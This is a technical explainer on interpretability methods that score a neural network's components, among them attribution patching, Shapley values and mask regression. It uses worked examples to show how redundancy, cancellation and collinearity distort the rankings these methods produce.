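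The other cause is cancellation between paths. A component can affect the output both directly and through later components, and the two effects may have opposite signs. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, for a total of 0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, giving −0.99 instead of −0.90, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

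Kramár and colleagues break up such cancellations with a method called GradDrop. They repeat the backward pass once per layer, setting the gradient through that layer to zero, and then average the absolute values of the estimates. Suppose the example comes from a 12-layer model and the whole indirect effect runs through one later layer. Dropping that layer gives an estimate of 1.00, dropping the component's own layer gives 0, and dropping any of the other ten gives 0.01. They divide the sum by 11 instead of 12 to account for the run that drops the component's own layer. The result is 0.10, which happens to equal the true effect in this example. In general, the method only makes it less likely that an important component gets an estimate near zero.

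As evidence for cancellation, "AtP*: An efficient and scalable method for localizing LLM behaviour to components" reports the ratio of direct effect to total effect for the three worst neuron misses that GradDrop corrected. Two had ratios of 5.35 and 12.2, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons that have a direct effect. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation there must have been between indirect paths.

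Attribution patching with both fixes is called AtP\*. GradDrop adds one backward pass per layer, and it helps less when researchers average over many prompts, because cancellation tends to depend on the prompt. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend AtP\* for single prompt pairs. For sets of prompts, they suggest using only the softmax correction for attention components and plain attribution patching for neurons.

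The AtP\* paper also describes a test for important components that the method still misses. The test patches random subsets of components, including each component with probability p. It then compares the average effect of the subsets that contain a given component with the average effect of those that don't. If effects add, the difference is that component's own effect.

The test's null hypothesis is that at least one component outside the top 1,024 has an effect of θ or more, so rejecting it rules out a miss of that size. The smallest θ for which the test rejects this hypothesis is an upper bound on the largest miss, at a chosen confidence level. This takes much less compute than patching every component, but it relies on effects being roughly additive. In the running example, removing a matters only if the subset also removes b, so the estimate for a is p. When p is small, this estimate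 is close to a's single-removal score of 0, so the test will not flag a and b as missed.

### Changing how the gradient is computed

Later methods change the gradient itself. EAP-IG, which combines edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, runs the model on a series of inputs between the corrupted and the clean one and averages the gradients. This reduces the chance that a single point with a near-zero gradient determines the score, but the amount of computation grows with the number of steps. Wu and colleagues use 200 steps in most of their experiments.

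Relevance patching (RelP) needs two forward passes and one backward pass, the same as the original method. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that passes the output backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs of each layer. In practice, this means running an ordinary backward pass but treating some quantities as constants, including the scaling factor in normalisation layers.

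Activation functions show why this can help. GPT-2's feed-forward blocks use GELU, which multiplies its input x by Φ(x), the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. At x = −0.75 the output is −0.17, and the slope is almost zero because the curve is at the bottom of a dip. The gradient therefore predicts that changing x to 0 would barely change the output. RelP holds Φ(−0.75) = 0.23 constant and correctly predicts a change of 0.75 × 0.23 = 0.17. For replacement values other than 0, RelP's prediction is still an approximation.

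Rezaei Jafari and colleagues measured how well each method's scores correlate with activation patching on 100 prompt pairs from the indirect-object task. For feed-forward outputs, the correlation rose from 0.195 with attribution patching to 0.992 with RelP in GPT-2 small, and from 0.006 to 0.956 in GPT-2 large. For attention outputs in GPT-2 small, RelP was slightly worse, at 0.962 against 0.979. In Qwen2-7B, the largest model they tested, RelP was better for every type of component, but its correlations were only 0.55 to 0.62. These are Pearson correlations, which a few very large scores can dominate, so a high value doesn't guarantee that a method will shortlist the same components as activation patching. The researchers also built circuits from SAE latents in Pythia-70M, and RelP's circuits reproduced the model's behaviour about as well as those from integrated gradients with 10 steps.

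Applying RelP's treatment of GELU to the running example would mean holding the ratio of min(1, a + b) to a + b constant. That ratio is 1/2 at the clean point, so a and b would each score 0.5, as they do with integrated gradients. Both redundant components would get credit, but their scores would be further from their removal scores than the plain gradient's are. A method can therefore agree better with activation patching overall and still disagree with it where components are redundant.

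GIM (gradient interaction modifications), the method that Edin and colleagues propose, is meant to depart from single-component removal. It estimates the effect of changing several interacting components together. The main interaction they study is within the softmax. Suppose a head gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to three positions, and the first two carry the same information. If either of those attention scores falls, the softmax moves weight to the other position and the output stays the same. They write the gradient for the attention score of position j as

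∂M/∂(scoreⱼ) = sⱼ × Σₖ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

where sₖ is the weight on position k and gₖ is the gradient with respect to that weight. If g is 1 for the first two positions and 0 for the third, the result is 0 for both of the positions that matter.

GIM flattens the softmax weights during the backward pass. If the weights became 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the same formula would give 0.08 for each of the first two positions, up to a constant factor. Edin and colleagues say they chose this step empirically because it best approximated joint ablation. GIM also treats the normalisation factor as a constant, which removes the rescaling effect that Rushing and Nanda identified as a source of self-repair.

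The third change corrects double counting in products. Suppose x = 3 feeds into both a query, 4x = 12, and a key, 5x = 15. Their product is 180, so setting x to 0 lowers it by 180. The gradient with respect to x is 4 × 15 + 12 × 5 = 120, so the estimated drop is 3 × 120 = 360, twice the actual drop. GIM halves the gradient at each such product.

Edin and colleagues report leading results for GIM on a circuit-finding benchmark, but GIM handles only the interactions it was designed for. In the running example, a and b interact through a cap on their sum, which involves no softmax, normalisation or product, so GIM would leave both scores at zero.

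### Conductance

Wu and colleagues identify a different problem, in the way EAP-IG weights the points along its path. Let α run from 0 at the corrupted input to 1 at the clean input, and let u(α) be a component's activation along the way. The two scores are

integrated gradients = [u(1) − u(0)] × ∫₀¹ (∂M/∂u) dα

conductance = ∫₀¹ (∂M/∂u) × (du/dα) dα

Integrated gradients averages the gradient over the path and multiplies the average by the activation's total change. Conductance, which Dhamdhere and colleagues proposed earlier for neurons, multiplies each gradient along the path by the activation's change at that point. The two agree if the activation changes at a constant rate, but activations inside a network usually don't, even when the input does. Both use the same gradients, so Wu and colleagues' method, conductance-based EAP (CEAP), takes about as much compute as EAP-IG.

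They justify conductance with a property called additive order preservation. Suppose the output is a sum of branches, F = Σ f_b(y_b), where y_b is the activation in branch b. Patching branch b then changes the output by exactly Δf_b, the change in that branch's term. A scoring method preserves additive order if, for any two branches, the one with the larger |Δf_b| gets the larger absolute score. They present a theorem that conductance has this property and integrated gradients does not.

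In a sum, the gradient with respect to y_b depends only on f_b. Conductance adds up this gradient times the change in y_b along the path, so it equals the total change in f_b, however unevenly y_b moves.

For integrated gradients, they construct a counterexample with two branches and an input that goes from 0 to 3. The first branch behaves as follows:

| Part of the path | Change in y₁ | Slope of the output in y₁ |
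|---|---|---|
| First third | 1/3 | 1 |
| Middle third | 1 | 0 |
| Last third | 1/3 | 1 |

This branch raises the output by 1/3 + 0 + 1/3 = 2/3. In the second branch, y₂ rises steadily from 0 to 3 and the output's slope with respect to y₂ is always 1/3, so the branch raises the output by 1 and should rank first. Conductance gives 2/3 and 1, which is the correct order. Integrated gradients multiplies the total change in y₁, 5/3, by the average slope, 2/3, to get 10/9. It gives the second branch 3 × 1/3 = 1, so it wrongly ranks the first branch higher. (The paper prints 10/3 and 3 because it omits a factor of 1/3 from both scores, but the order is the same.) The first branch's score is too high because most of the change in y₁ happens where y₁ has no effect on the output.

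Wu and colleagues argue that sums of branches are relevant because the residual stream is itself a sum. However, later layers process that sum non-linearly, and the theorem doesn't cover interactions between branches. In the running example, a, b and c all change at a constant rate, so conductance gives the same scores as integrated gradients. Conductance thus corrects the weighting along the path but doesn't resolve how to score redundant components.

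In their experiments, Wu and colleagues report that CEAP's circuits vary no more than EAP-IG's, and sometimes less, when the prompts are resampled, but that CEAP's circuits are not consistently better at reproducing the model's behaviour. They suggest that CEAP lacks a consistent advantage here because patching the excluded edges moves the activations off the path on which both methods computed their scores. They also warn that conductance omits any effect caused by a sudden jump in the output. Such jumps can occur in networks that keep only the k largest activations and set the rest to zero, as some SAEs also do.

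## Shapley values for components

A removal score measures a component's effect when everything else is present, and a restoration score measures it when everything else is absent. The Shapley value averages over both cases and all the ones in between. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way for the players in a cooperative game to divide what they earn together. Here the players are components, and V(S) is the output metric when only the components in the set S are active and the rest have baseline values. With n components, the Shapley value of component i is

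φᵢ = (1/n) Σ [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

The sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of such sets with the same size as S. The difference in square brackets is i's marginal contribution to S. The result equals the average amount V rises when i is switched on, taken over all possible orders of switching on the components one at a time.

In the running example, y = min(1, a + b) + 0.4c, component a raises the output by 1 if it joins before b and by 0 if it joins after. Each case happens in half of the orders, so a scores 0.5, and so does b. Component c adds 0.4 whenever it joins. Integrated gradients gave the same three scores, but the two methods can differ. For the output a × b², the integrated gradients scores are 1/3 for a and 2/3 for b, while the Shapley values are 1/2 each.

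Shapley values also work for y = min(1, ab + cd), giving each of the four components a score of 0.25, where removing or restoring one component at a time gave them all zero. But they don't show how components combine. If the output is a × b, both components are needed and each scores 0.5, but each also scores 0.5 when either is enough. The difference matters to someone who wants to stop the behaviour, because disabling a alone works when both are needed and does nothing when either is enough.

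*Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) lists four properties, or axioms, that together single out the Shapley value:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the difference between the output with all components and the output with none.
- Missingness: a component that never changes the output, whatever else is present, scores zero.
- Symmetry: two components that make the same difference to every set of other components get the same score.
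- Linearity: if the metric is a sum of two metrics, each component's score is the sum of its two scores. The score for an average over prompts is therefore the average of the scores on single prompts.

The uniqueness proof writes any metric as a sum of terms, each of which is nonzero only when every component in some set is present. For each term, missingness assigns zero credit to components outside the set, and symmetry and efficiency force an equal split among those inside it. For example, if a and b are each 0 or 1, then min(1, a + b) = a + b − ab, so a gets 1 from the first term and half of −1 from the last, for a total of 1/2. The axioms define a fair division of credit, but they don't imply that the component with the largest share is the best one to inspect.

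### Sampling orders

An exact calculation needs V for all 2ⁿ sets, so researchers sample random orders of the components and average each component's marginal contributions. One order gives one marginal contribution per component and takes about n evaluations of V, each a run of the model on a batch of prompts. The estimate is unbiased, and its error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders.

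Redundancy makes the estimates noisier. Component c adds 0.4 in every order, so a single order gives its exact score, but a adds either 1 or 0. With 25 sampled orders, a or b ranks below c in about 23% of repetitions because its estimate falls below 0.4. With 100 orders, this happens in about 3.5%. Extra computing time can remove this instability, but not the instability caused by the choice of baseline.

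Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, applied Shapley values to filters in image networks. A filter is a unit that responds to one local pattern anywhere in the image, and they ablated it by fixing its output at its mean. Their main test case, Inception-v3, has 17,216 filters, so they used two shortcuts. They removed filters in random order and stopped once accuracy fell below a threshold, counting the contributions of the remaining filters as zero. They also kept sampling only the filters whose confidence interval still contained the 100th-largest estimate, since they only wanted to identify the top 100.

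On a smaller network, SqueezeNet, this adaptive sampling needed 8.7% as many samples as plain sampling, and the Shapley values from the two methods had a rank correlation of 0.988. Estimating the values for Inception-v3 still took about 45 million forward passes on batches of 128 images, or 21 hours on 100 machines.

The resulting shortlist was clearly important to the network. Removing the top 10 filters lowered test accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%, while removing 20 random filters made no difference. Ghorbani and Zou also compared Shapley values with conductance, using a similar amount of computation for each. For the class "carousel", removing the top 20 filters by Shapley value left 8% accuracy on that class, compared with 40% for the top 20 by conductance. Drops this large mean that the remaining filters could not compensate for the missing ones, but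 they don't show that every filter on the list matters.

Removing a random 10% of Inception-v3's filters breaks the network, so nearly all the credit in its Shapley values comes from the first tenth of each removal order. Suppose that a, b and c are part of such a network. Removing a lowers performance only if b has already been removed, which is true in about 5% of cases within the first tenth of a random order. The average drop is then 0.05 for a and 0.4 for c, close to the results of single removal. Shapley values handle redundancy well only if the network still works with many of its parts missing.

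### Values for attention heads

Held and Yang (2022), in *Shapley Head Pruning*, scored the 144 attention heads of XLM-R Base, a multilingual language model they had fine-tuned only on English data. The value function V was accuracy on 512 examples in a given language, with an absent head's output set to zero. To remove harmful heads, they pruned every head whose score was negative with high confidence. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, removing 4 to 9 heads per language raised accuracy by an average of 1.59 points over 15 languages. Removing the same number of heads according to a gradient-based score left accuracy roughly unchanged. Held and Yang attribute this to the gradient score having no sign, so that it is good at finding heads with little effect but not harmful ones.

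The results on part-of-speech tagging were more uneven. Accuracy in Chinese rose from 50.2% to 62.6%, but only 6 of the 13 languages improved. The method found no harmful heads in the other seven.

Three separate runs identified the same negative heads, which is encouraging for reproducibility, but these are only a handful of heads at the bottom of the ranking. The order at the top could still vary between runs. The rankings also correlated strongly between languages, except for Swahili. One head in layer 6 had a positive score for Swahili and a strongly negative one for the other 14 languages, so a head's rank in one language can be wrong for another.

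Held and Yang stopped removing heads in each order once fewer than half remained, to bias the scores towards effects in a mostly intact network. In the running example, suppose a, b and c are among many other heads. When a is removed in the first half of an order, b has already been removed a quarter of the time. Averaged over first-half removals, a scores 0.25 and c scores 0.4, so this shortcut alone reverses the ranking. Even with the shortcut, the calculation took about 100 times as much computation as the gradient score and several days on a single graphics processor.

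In *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values*, Fekete and Bjerva (2024) used the same procedure to test whether related grammatical constructions depend on the same heads. They computed a separate set of head scores for each of 67 constructions in BERT and RoBERTa, two English models with 144 heads each. V was the model's accuracy at telling which of two sentences is grammatical. They grouped constructions with similar scores into ten clusters per model, and six of the ten largely matched between the models.

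Fekete and Bjerva then removed the top 10 heads for one construction and measured how much accuracy fell on others. In three of the six matching clusters in BERT, constructions in the same cluster lost significantly more accuracy than constructions outside it. This happened in only two of 125 random clusters. For the other three matching clusters, they suggest that the knowledge may be spread over more than 10 heads or that the clusters mix different phenomena. They also warn that zero ablation and sampling both make the scores less certain.

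*A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) applies Shapley values to a newer language model, TinyLlama. It uses an approximation based on pairs of heads to score the model's 704 heads on 500 grade-school maths problems, and finds the most important heads in layers 8 to 16.

Some head rankings labelled "SHAP", after a popular method for estimating Shapley values, measure how much each head's data contributes to a separate classifier's predictions, rather than how much the head contributes to the model's output. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) trains a classifier on measurements from the heads and computes the Shapley values of its inputs. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) does the same with attention patterns that distinguish correct from incorrect outputs. A head can help to predict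 whether an answer is correct without contributing to the answer, so these rankings need a causal test. The second paper runs one by zeroing up to 800 of the selected heads and comparing the effect with zeroing random heads.

### Credit dilution

Suppose four interchangeable components replace the redundant pair:

y = min(1, a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄) + 0.4c

Whichever copy joins first adds 1 and the others add nothing. Each copy is first among the four in a quarter of the orders, so each scores 0.25, and c now ranks first with 0.4. The copies' scores still sum to 1, but each copy's score depends on how many copies there are.

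| Number of copies | Shapley value of each | Removal score of each | Restoration score of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |

Three copies are enough for each to score below c. If the model also had ten separate components worth 0.4 each, a top-10 list would contain all ten and none of the copies, even though the copies' mechanism contributes 1. This ranking would be perfectly reproducible given enough sampled orders.

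Dilution follows from the axioms, because efficiency fixes the sum of the scores and symmetry gives interchangeable components equal scores. *InstaSHAP* (2025) describes the general rule that Shapley values divide each interaction evenly among the variables involved. Integrated gradients also gives each copy 0.25. Under both methods, the scores depend on how finely a researcher divides the model. If a larger SAE dictionary splits one concept across several latents, each latent can score lower even though the model hasn't changed.

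Dropping efficiency doesn't help. A copy adds something only when the other three are absent, so if every other component is present independently with probability 1/2, the copy scores 1/8 and the four copies together score only 0.5. Approximations can do worse, making a useful component look harmful. One that keeps only single and pairwise effects, measured from the fully ablated model, gives a copy 1 for its own effect and −1/2 for each of its three overlaps, for a total of −0.5.

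Ghorbani and Zou found some indirect evidence of dilution in real networks. They trained a second SqueezeNet with dropout on its filters, which they presume encourages redundancy, and its Shapley values were more concentrated around zero. Removing the top 30 filters could still destroy that network's performance, so its filters were far from fully redundant.

The natural remedy is to assign credit to groups of components. The Owen value averages a component's marginal contribution over only those orders in which the members of each group join one after another. The members' values add up to the Shapley value that the group would get as a single player. If the four copies form one group, the group scores 1 and c scores 0.4, so a ranking of groups puts the larger mechanism first. Each copy still scores 0.25, less than c, so the remedy works only if researchers rank and inspect groups.

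Owen values also require the right groups. If a₁, a₂ and a₃ form one group and a₄ is alone in another, each group scores 0.5, so a₄ gets 0.5 while each of its identical copies gets about 0.17. Grouping by co-activation can produce mistakes like this because redundant components need not be active together. Joint ablation tests redundancy more directly but takes many more runs. Large groups also have an advantage, since twenty unrelated components worth 0.05 each would together tie with the four copies. Owen values are most useful when independent evidence supports the groups.

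### What fills in for the absent parts

V(S) also depends on the values that stand in for absent components. Researchers have studied this choice mainly for model inputs. The independent version, also called marginal or interventional, draws the absent inputs from their overall distribution, regardless of the values of the present inputs. The conditional version draws them from the cases that match the present values. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, note that SHAP was originally defined with the conditional version, but most software uses the independent one because it is easier to compute. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2021) worked on better approximations for dependent inputs.

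Independent draws create combinations that never occur, such as a toddler's height with an adult's weight, and a model's behaviour on these may mean little. The conditional version avoids such combinations, but it can credit an input only because it is correlated with another. For example, a model might return its first input and ignore the second, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. Both inputs are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is 0.8, and both equal 1 in the case to explain.

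| Inputs present | V, independent version | V, conditional version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0.8 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The independent version gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0. In the conditional version, knowing that x₂ is 1 raises the expected value of x₁ to 0.8. So x₂, which the model doesn't use, scores (0.8 + 0)/2 = 0.4, and x₁ scores 0.6. Bilodeau and colleagues report that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2020) showed that the conditional version can give large scores to completely irrelevant inputs. They also cite simple cases from Kumar and colleagues (2020) in which exactly computed SHAP values conflict with human intuition.

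The conditional version does measure something sensible, which is how much each input reveals about the output. Even for that purpose, removal scores and Shapley values fail in different cases. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) works out the case where the signal is the average of two correlated inputs. If their correlation is 0.8, the signal has a variance of 0.9, and one input alone explains 0.81 of it. Removing either input therefore reduces the explained variance by only 0.09, even though the signal depends equally on both. Their Shapley values are 0.45 each. A proxy, which merely correlates with an input that matters, correctly gets a removal score of zero, but its Shapley value is positive.

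A ranking meant to show which components a model uses needs the independent version. Interpretability researchers normally use it already, because they can overwrite an activation without regard to the others. Ghorbani and Zou overwrite activations with means, and Held and Yang use zeros. Like any ablation, these replacements can push the model into states that it never reaches by itself.

### An impossibility theorem

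Bilodeau and colleagues prove a limit on what can be learned about a model's inputs from Shapley values and integrated gradients. Their theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus the average output over the baseline distribution. It is linear, in their sense, if each input to a model that is a sum of functions of single inputs gets the score it would get from its own function alone. The proof covers only the independent version of SHAP, though Bilodeau and colleagues expect similar results for the conditional version.

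The theorem concerns local questions, such as whether a small increase in one input would raise the output. It assumes that the input can vary within a range around its current value, and that the baseline distribution includes some values outside the small neighbourhood that the question is about. It also assumes that the class of possible models contains functions that behave in any specified way inside the neighbourhood and are piecewise linear outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size usually meet this last condition.

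Suppose a rule uses only the scores to decide between any two local behaviours, such as rising and falling. Let p be the rule's lowest probability of being right over all models that rise, and q its lowest probability over all models that fall. By the theorem, p + q ≤ 1 for every such rule. Tossing a coin without looking at the model already achieves p + q = 1, so in this sense the methods can do no better than guessing.

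Even with a single input, a Shapley value doesn't determine how the output responds to small changes near the input's current value, because the score also depends on the output at the baseline. Suppose the current value is 1 and the baseline is 0. Completeness then forces the score to equal f(1) − f(0). The functions f(a) = a and f(a) = min(1, 2a) both get a score of 1, but near a = 1 the first is rising and the second is flat. A third function that climbs from 0 to 1.5 at a = 0.75 and then drops to 1 at a = 1 also gets a score of 1, although it is falling as it reaches a = 1.

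This is a worst-case result. Without knowing more about the model, a user cannot be sure of beating a coin toss, but trained networks might well be easier than the worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with ten trained networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. In almost all the experiments, SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing, both at telling which direction of change in an input would raise the output and at telling whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on images.

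For model components, the theorem matters most for steering. The activations of one layer are inputs to the layers above it, so a high Shapley or integrated-gradients score for an SAE latent does not guarantee that turning the latent up slightly will strengthen the behaviour. The theorem is much less relevant to ablation. With a single input, the score is f(1) − f(0), which is exactly the effect of setting the input to its baseline. Shapley values mispredict the effects of ablation because components interact, as when component a scores 0.5 but removing it changes nothing. The theorem also does not apply to Held and Yang's on/off gates, since a head that is either present or absent has no nearby values.

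Components raise a further problem that inputs don't, because one component's output can depend on another's. In Heimersheim and Nanda's toy circuit for "Nobel Peace Prize", a neuron uses information that an earlier head has copied. If a "present" component computes its output from whatever reaches it, the circuit works only when both the head and the neuron are present, so each gets half the credit. If a present component instead keeps its activation from the clean run, and an absent one keeps its activation from the corrupted run, the neuron gets all the credit and the head gets none. The Shapley formula is the same in both cases, so a published head ranking is hard to interpret without knowing which definition of "present" was used.

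Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then testing it by running the model. They calculate that about 20,000 evaluations would be enough to check ten inputs for sensitivity to small changes with over 90% power and no false alarms, if the output cannot change too steeply. Dupre la Tour and Mossing similarly test each latent on a top-100 list by steering it, using the ranking only to choose which latents to test.

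## Regression scores and collinearity

Researchers can also score many components at once by fitting a linear regression and ranking the components by their coefficients. In an observational regression, they run the model normally on many prompts and use the components' activations to predict a label or a behaviour, such as whether the model's answer is correct. In a mask regression, they switch off a new random selection of components on each of many runs, then predict the output from which components were left on.

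A mask coefficient already measures the effect of an intervention, but an observational regression needs a causal test, as do the classifier-based head rankings labelled "SHAP". Mask coefficients and observational regression coefficients also behave differently when components activate together.

### Correlated activations

Strong correlation among the predictors in a regression is called collinearity. Take two predictors x₁ and x₂, each scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, with correlation ρ. The outcome is y = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + noise, where the noise has variance σ², and there are n prompts. Rewriting the equation in terms of the predictors' sum and difference gives

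y = ½(β₁ + β₂)(x₁ + x₂) + ½(β₁ − β₂)(x₁ − x₂) + noise

The sum and the difference are uncorrelated, so least squares estimates each of the new coefficients as if the other term were absent. The variance of such an estimate is σ² divided by n times the predictor's own variance, which is 2(1 + ρ) for the sum and 2(1 − ρ) for the difference. Doubling a coefficient to get rid of the ½ multiplies its variance by four, so for the estimates b₁ and b₂:

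variance of b₁ − b₂ = (σ²/n) × 2/(1 − ρ)

variance of b₁ + b₂ = (σ²/n) × 2/(1 + ρ)

With no correlation, both factors are 2. At ρ = 0.95, the factor is 40 for the difference and about 1.03 for the sum. The two predictors then rarely differ much, so the data contain little evidence about their separate effects but plenty about their combined effect.

Suppose the true coefficients are 0.30 and 0.25, with σ² = 1 and 1,000 prompts. At ρ = 0.95, their total of 0.55 has a standard error of 0.03, while their difference of 0.05 has a standard error of 0.20. The regression puts the two components in the wrong order in about 40% of repetitions, compared with 13% if they were uncorrelated. Reducing that rate to 13% at ρ = 0.95 would take 20,000 prompts. If ten predictors all have pairwise correlations of 0.95, the variance is still 40σ²/n for the difference between any two and about 1.05σ²/n for the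 total of all ten, where n is the number of prompts.

### Random masks

There is little evidence because ordinary prompts rarely activate one component without the other. Mask regression avoids this problem because the researcher chooses which components are on. If the researcher sets each component's state with a separate random draw, the on/off indicators are uncorrelated, however strongly the components co-activate. If the researcher instead ablates a fixed number of the N components each time, the correlation between two indicators is −1/(N − 1), which is negligible when N is in the thousands.

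Masking components independently removes collinearity from the regression but not redundancy from the model. In the running example, y = min(1, a + b) + 0.4c, suppose each mask keeps each component with probability p. Because the indicators are independent, with enough masks the coefficient of a is the average output with a on minus the average output with a off. The random-subset test for attribution patching makes the same comparison. Switching a off lowers the output by 1 if b is also off, which has probability 1 − p, and otherwise changes nothing. So a and b each get a coefficient of 1 − p, while c gets 0.4.

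| Share of components ablated | Coefficient of a and of b | Coefficient of c |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 40% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.4 |

Ablating 10% of components puts c first, and ablating 50% puts a and b first. As the ablated share approaches zero, the coefficients of a, b and c approach their removal scores (0, 0 and 0.4), and as it approaches 100% they approach the restoration scores (1, 1 and 0.4). Averaging equally over all shares gives a and b 0.5 each, which is their Shapley value. With four interchangeable copies instead of two, each copy's coefficient is the cube of the ablated share, (1 − p)³, so the copies rank above c only when the masks ablate more than about 74% of components.

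This problem can occur even when the regression fits well. At 10% ablation, the fitted equation is 0.81 + 0.1a + 0.1b + 0.4c, and its predictions correlate at 0.82 with the true outputs over random masks. But it predicts that removing both a and b will lower the output by 0.2, when the output actually falls by 1. Only one mask in a hundred removes both, so that case carries little weight in the fit.

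### COAR

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, developed COAR (component attribution via regression), a mask regression fitted separately for each input. For image classifiers, the components are mostly convolution filters, which they ablate by setting the weights to zero. The output metric is the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit.

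They tested whether the coefficients could predict the effect of new random masks. For one of their models, ResNet-50, an image classifier with 22,720 filters, they fitted the regression on 100,000 masks, each ablating 5% of the filters. On new masks of the same size, the predicted and actual outputs had an average correlation of 0.65. Adding up single-filter ablation scores, the best of the four alternatives they tried, gave 0.34.

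That gap is evidence that filters interact, because single-filter scores would predict joint ablation perfectly if the effects simply added. Single-filter scores still measure exactly the effect of removing a single filter. The test also favors COAR because it uses the same kind of mask as COAR's training data.

The method also works on language models. Shah and colleagues divided GPT-2 into 64,512 weight vectors, a much finer division than heads, and ablated 2.5% of them at a time. The average correlation was 0.85 on short children's stories. For Phi-2, a later and larger model, it was 0.66 on yes/no questions about a passage.

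Shah and colleagues also tested whether the components with extreme scores matter. To make ResNet-50 "forget" the class "chain-link fence", they compared each filter's coefficients on images of that class with its coefficients on other images, and ablated the eight filters that differed most. Accuracy on the class fell from 66% to 20%, while overall accuracy stayed about the same. The eight filters, chosen from 22,720, therefore included some that the class depends on, but the test does not show how many others were missed.

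Shah and colleagues wanted to ablate a small enough share of the filters that the damaged network still resembled the original. Ablating 15% substantially reduced the accuracy of their ResNets, so they used 5% or 10%. In the running example, c ranks well above the redundant pair at those shares. They also fitted ResNet-50 at both shares and found that the 5% coefficients better predicted the effects of small ablations, while the 10% coefficients better predicted those of larger ones. Neither set is the correct one, because each describes a network with a different amount of damage.

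A gentler intervention allows larger shares. In an experiment on a smaller ResNet that halved activations instead of zeroing weights, the correlation stayed above 0.75 for most shares between 1% and 40%. But halving can hide redundancy completely. In the running example, halving both a and b leaves their sum at 1, so the first term doesn't change and both components score zero at every share.

The other limitation is compute. The three main image experiments used between 50,000 and 200,000 forward passes per input. Shah and colleagues found that COAR still predicted ResNet-50's output better than single-filter scores did with 20,000 masks, a fifth of the original number. But the regression has 22,720 coefficients, and least squares cannot determine each one uniquely from so few masks. Accurate predictions of the output therefore do not guarantee a well-determined ranking. A dictionary of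 2 million SAE latents would need at least 2 million masks, unless researchers assume that most coefficients are zero and use a method such as the lasso.

### Equally good models with opposite rankings

The flat direction that makes β₁ − β₂ hard to estimate also lets quite different models fit the same data almost equally well. In the earlier example with ρ = 0.95, changing the coefficients from 0.30 and 0.25 to 0.20 and 0.35 reverses their order but raises the expected squared error only from 1 to 1.001. When many models perform almost equally well but use their inputs differently, this is called the Rashomon effect.

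Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turn this into a theorem about rankings. Their setting is the ranking of a model's input features when somebody trains the model repeatedly. Let φⱼ(f) be the score of feature j in model f. They consider three properties that a ranking might have:

- Faithful: for every model f, the ranking puts j above k whenever φⱼ(f) > φₖ(f).
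- Stable: the ranking is the same for all models.
- Total: for any two features, the ranking puts one above the other. (The paper calls this "complete", but it has nothing to do with the completeness of Shapley values.)

By the theorem, no ranking has all three properties if, for some pair of features j and k, φⱼ(f) > φₖ(f) in one model f but φₖ(f′) > φⱼ(f′) in another model f′.

To prove this, suppose that a ranking is faithful, stable and total. Since it is total, it puts either j above k or k above j. If it puts j above k, then by stability it does so for f′ too, but faithfulness to f′ requires k above j. If it puts k above j, the same contradiction arises with f. So no such ranking exists.

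The conclusion nearly restates the assumption, because if two models order a pair differently, no single order can agree with both. Caraker and colleagues describe the proof as deliberately simple and see their contribution as identifying the right abstraction. They also checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. This confirms that the conclusion follows from the assumption, but whether the assumption holds for a given dataset must be tested empirically.

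Collinearity matters because it makes the proof's assumption likely to hold, although the proof doesn't use correlation. If two features are exactly interchangeable in the data, swapping them inside a trained model produces an equally accurate model with their scores swapped. A training method that treats the two alike will then produce each order half the time. For linear regression, Caraker and colleagues also derive the variance formula for b₁ − b₂ as a lower bound, so no unbiased estimator of this difference can have lower variance than least squares.

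### How often the order flips

Caraker and colleagues measured how often retraining reverses the order of two features, where 50% is the rate expected by chance. Their main example is a breast tumour dataset whose features are 30 measurements of cell nuclei. They trained 50 gradient-boosted tree models on it and ranked the features by average absolute SHAP value.

| Pair of measurements | Correlation | Flip rate |
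|---|---|---|
| Worst perimeter, worst area | 0.98 | 48% |
| Worst radius, worst perimeter | 0.99 | 36% |
| Mean radius, mean perimeter | 0.99 | 28% |
| Mean area, mean concave points | 0.82 | 2% |

Two correlated features change places often only when their average scores are also close, relative to how much the difference between the scores varies across retrained models. If that difference is approximately normal and its mean equals its standard deviation, the order reverses in about 16% of retrained models. In a simulated credit dataset, income and credit score had a correlation of 0.98 but never changed places, because one was clearly more important. In real loan data, all three correlated pairs kept their order.

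Both retraining and changes in the data split contributed to the variation in the breast tumour experiment. With a different split into training and test data for each run, 162 of the 435 pairs had flip rates above 10%. The number fell to 102 when Caraker and colleagues fixed the split.

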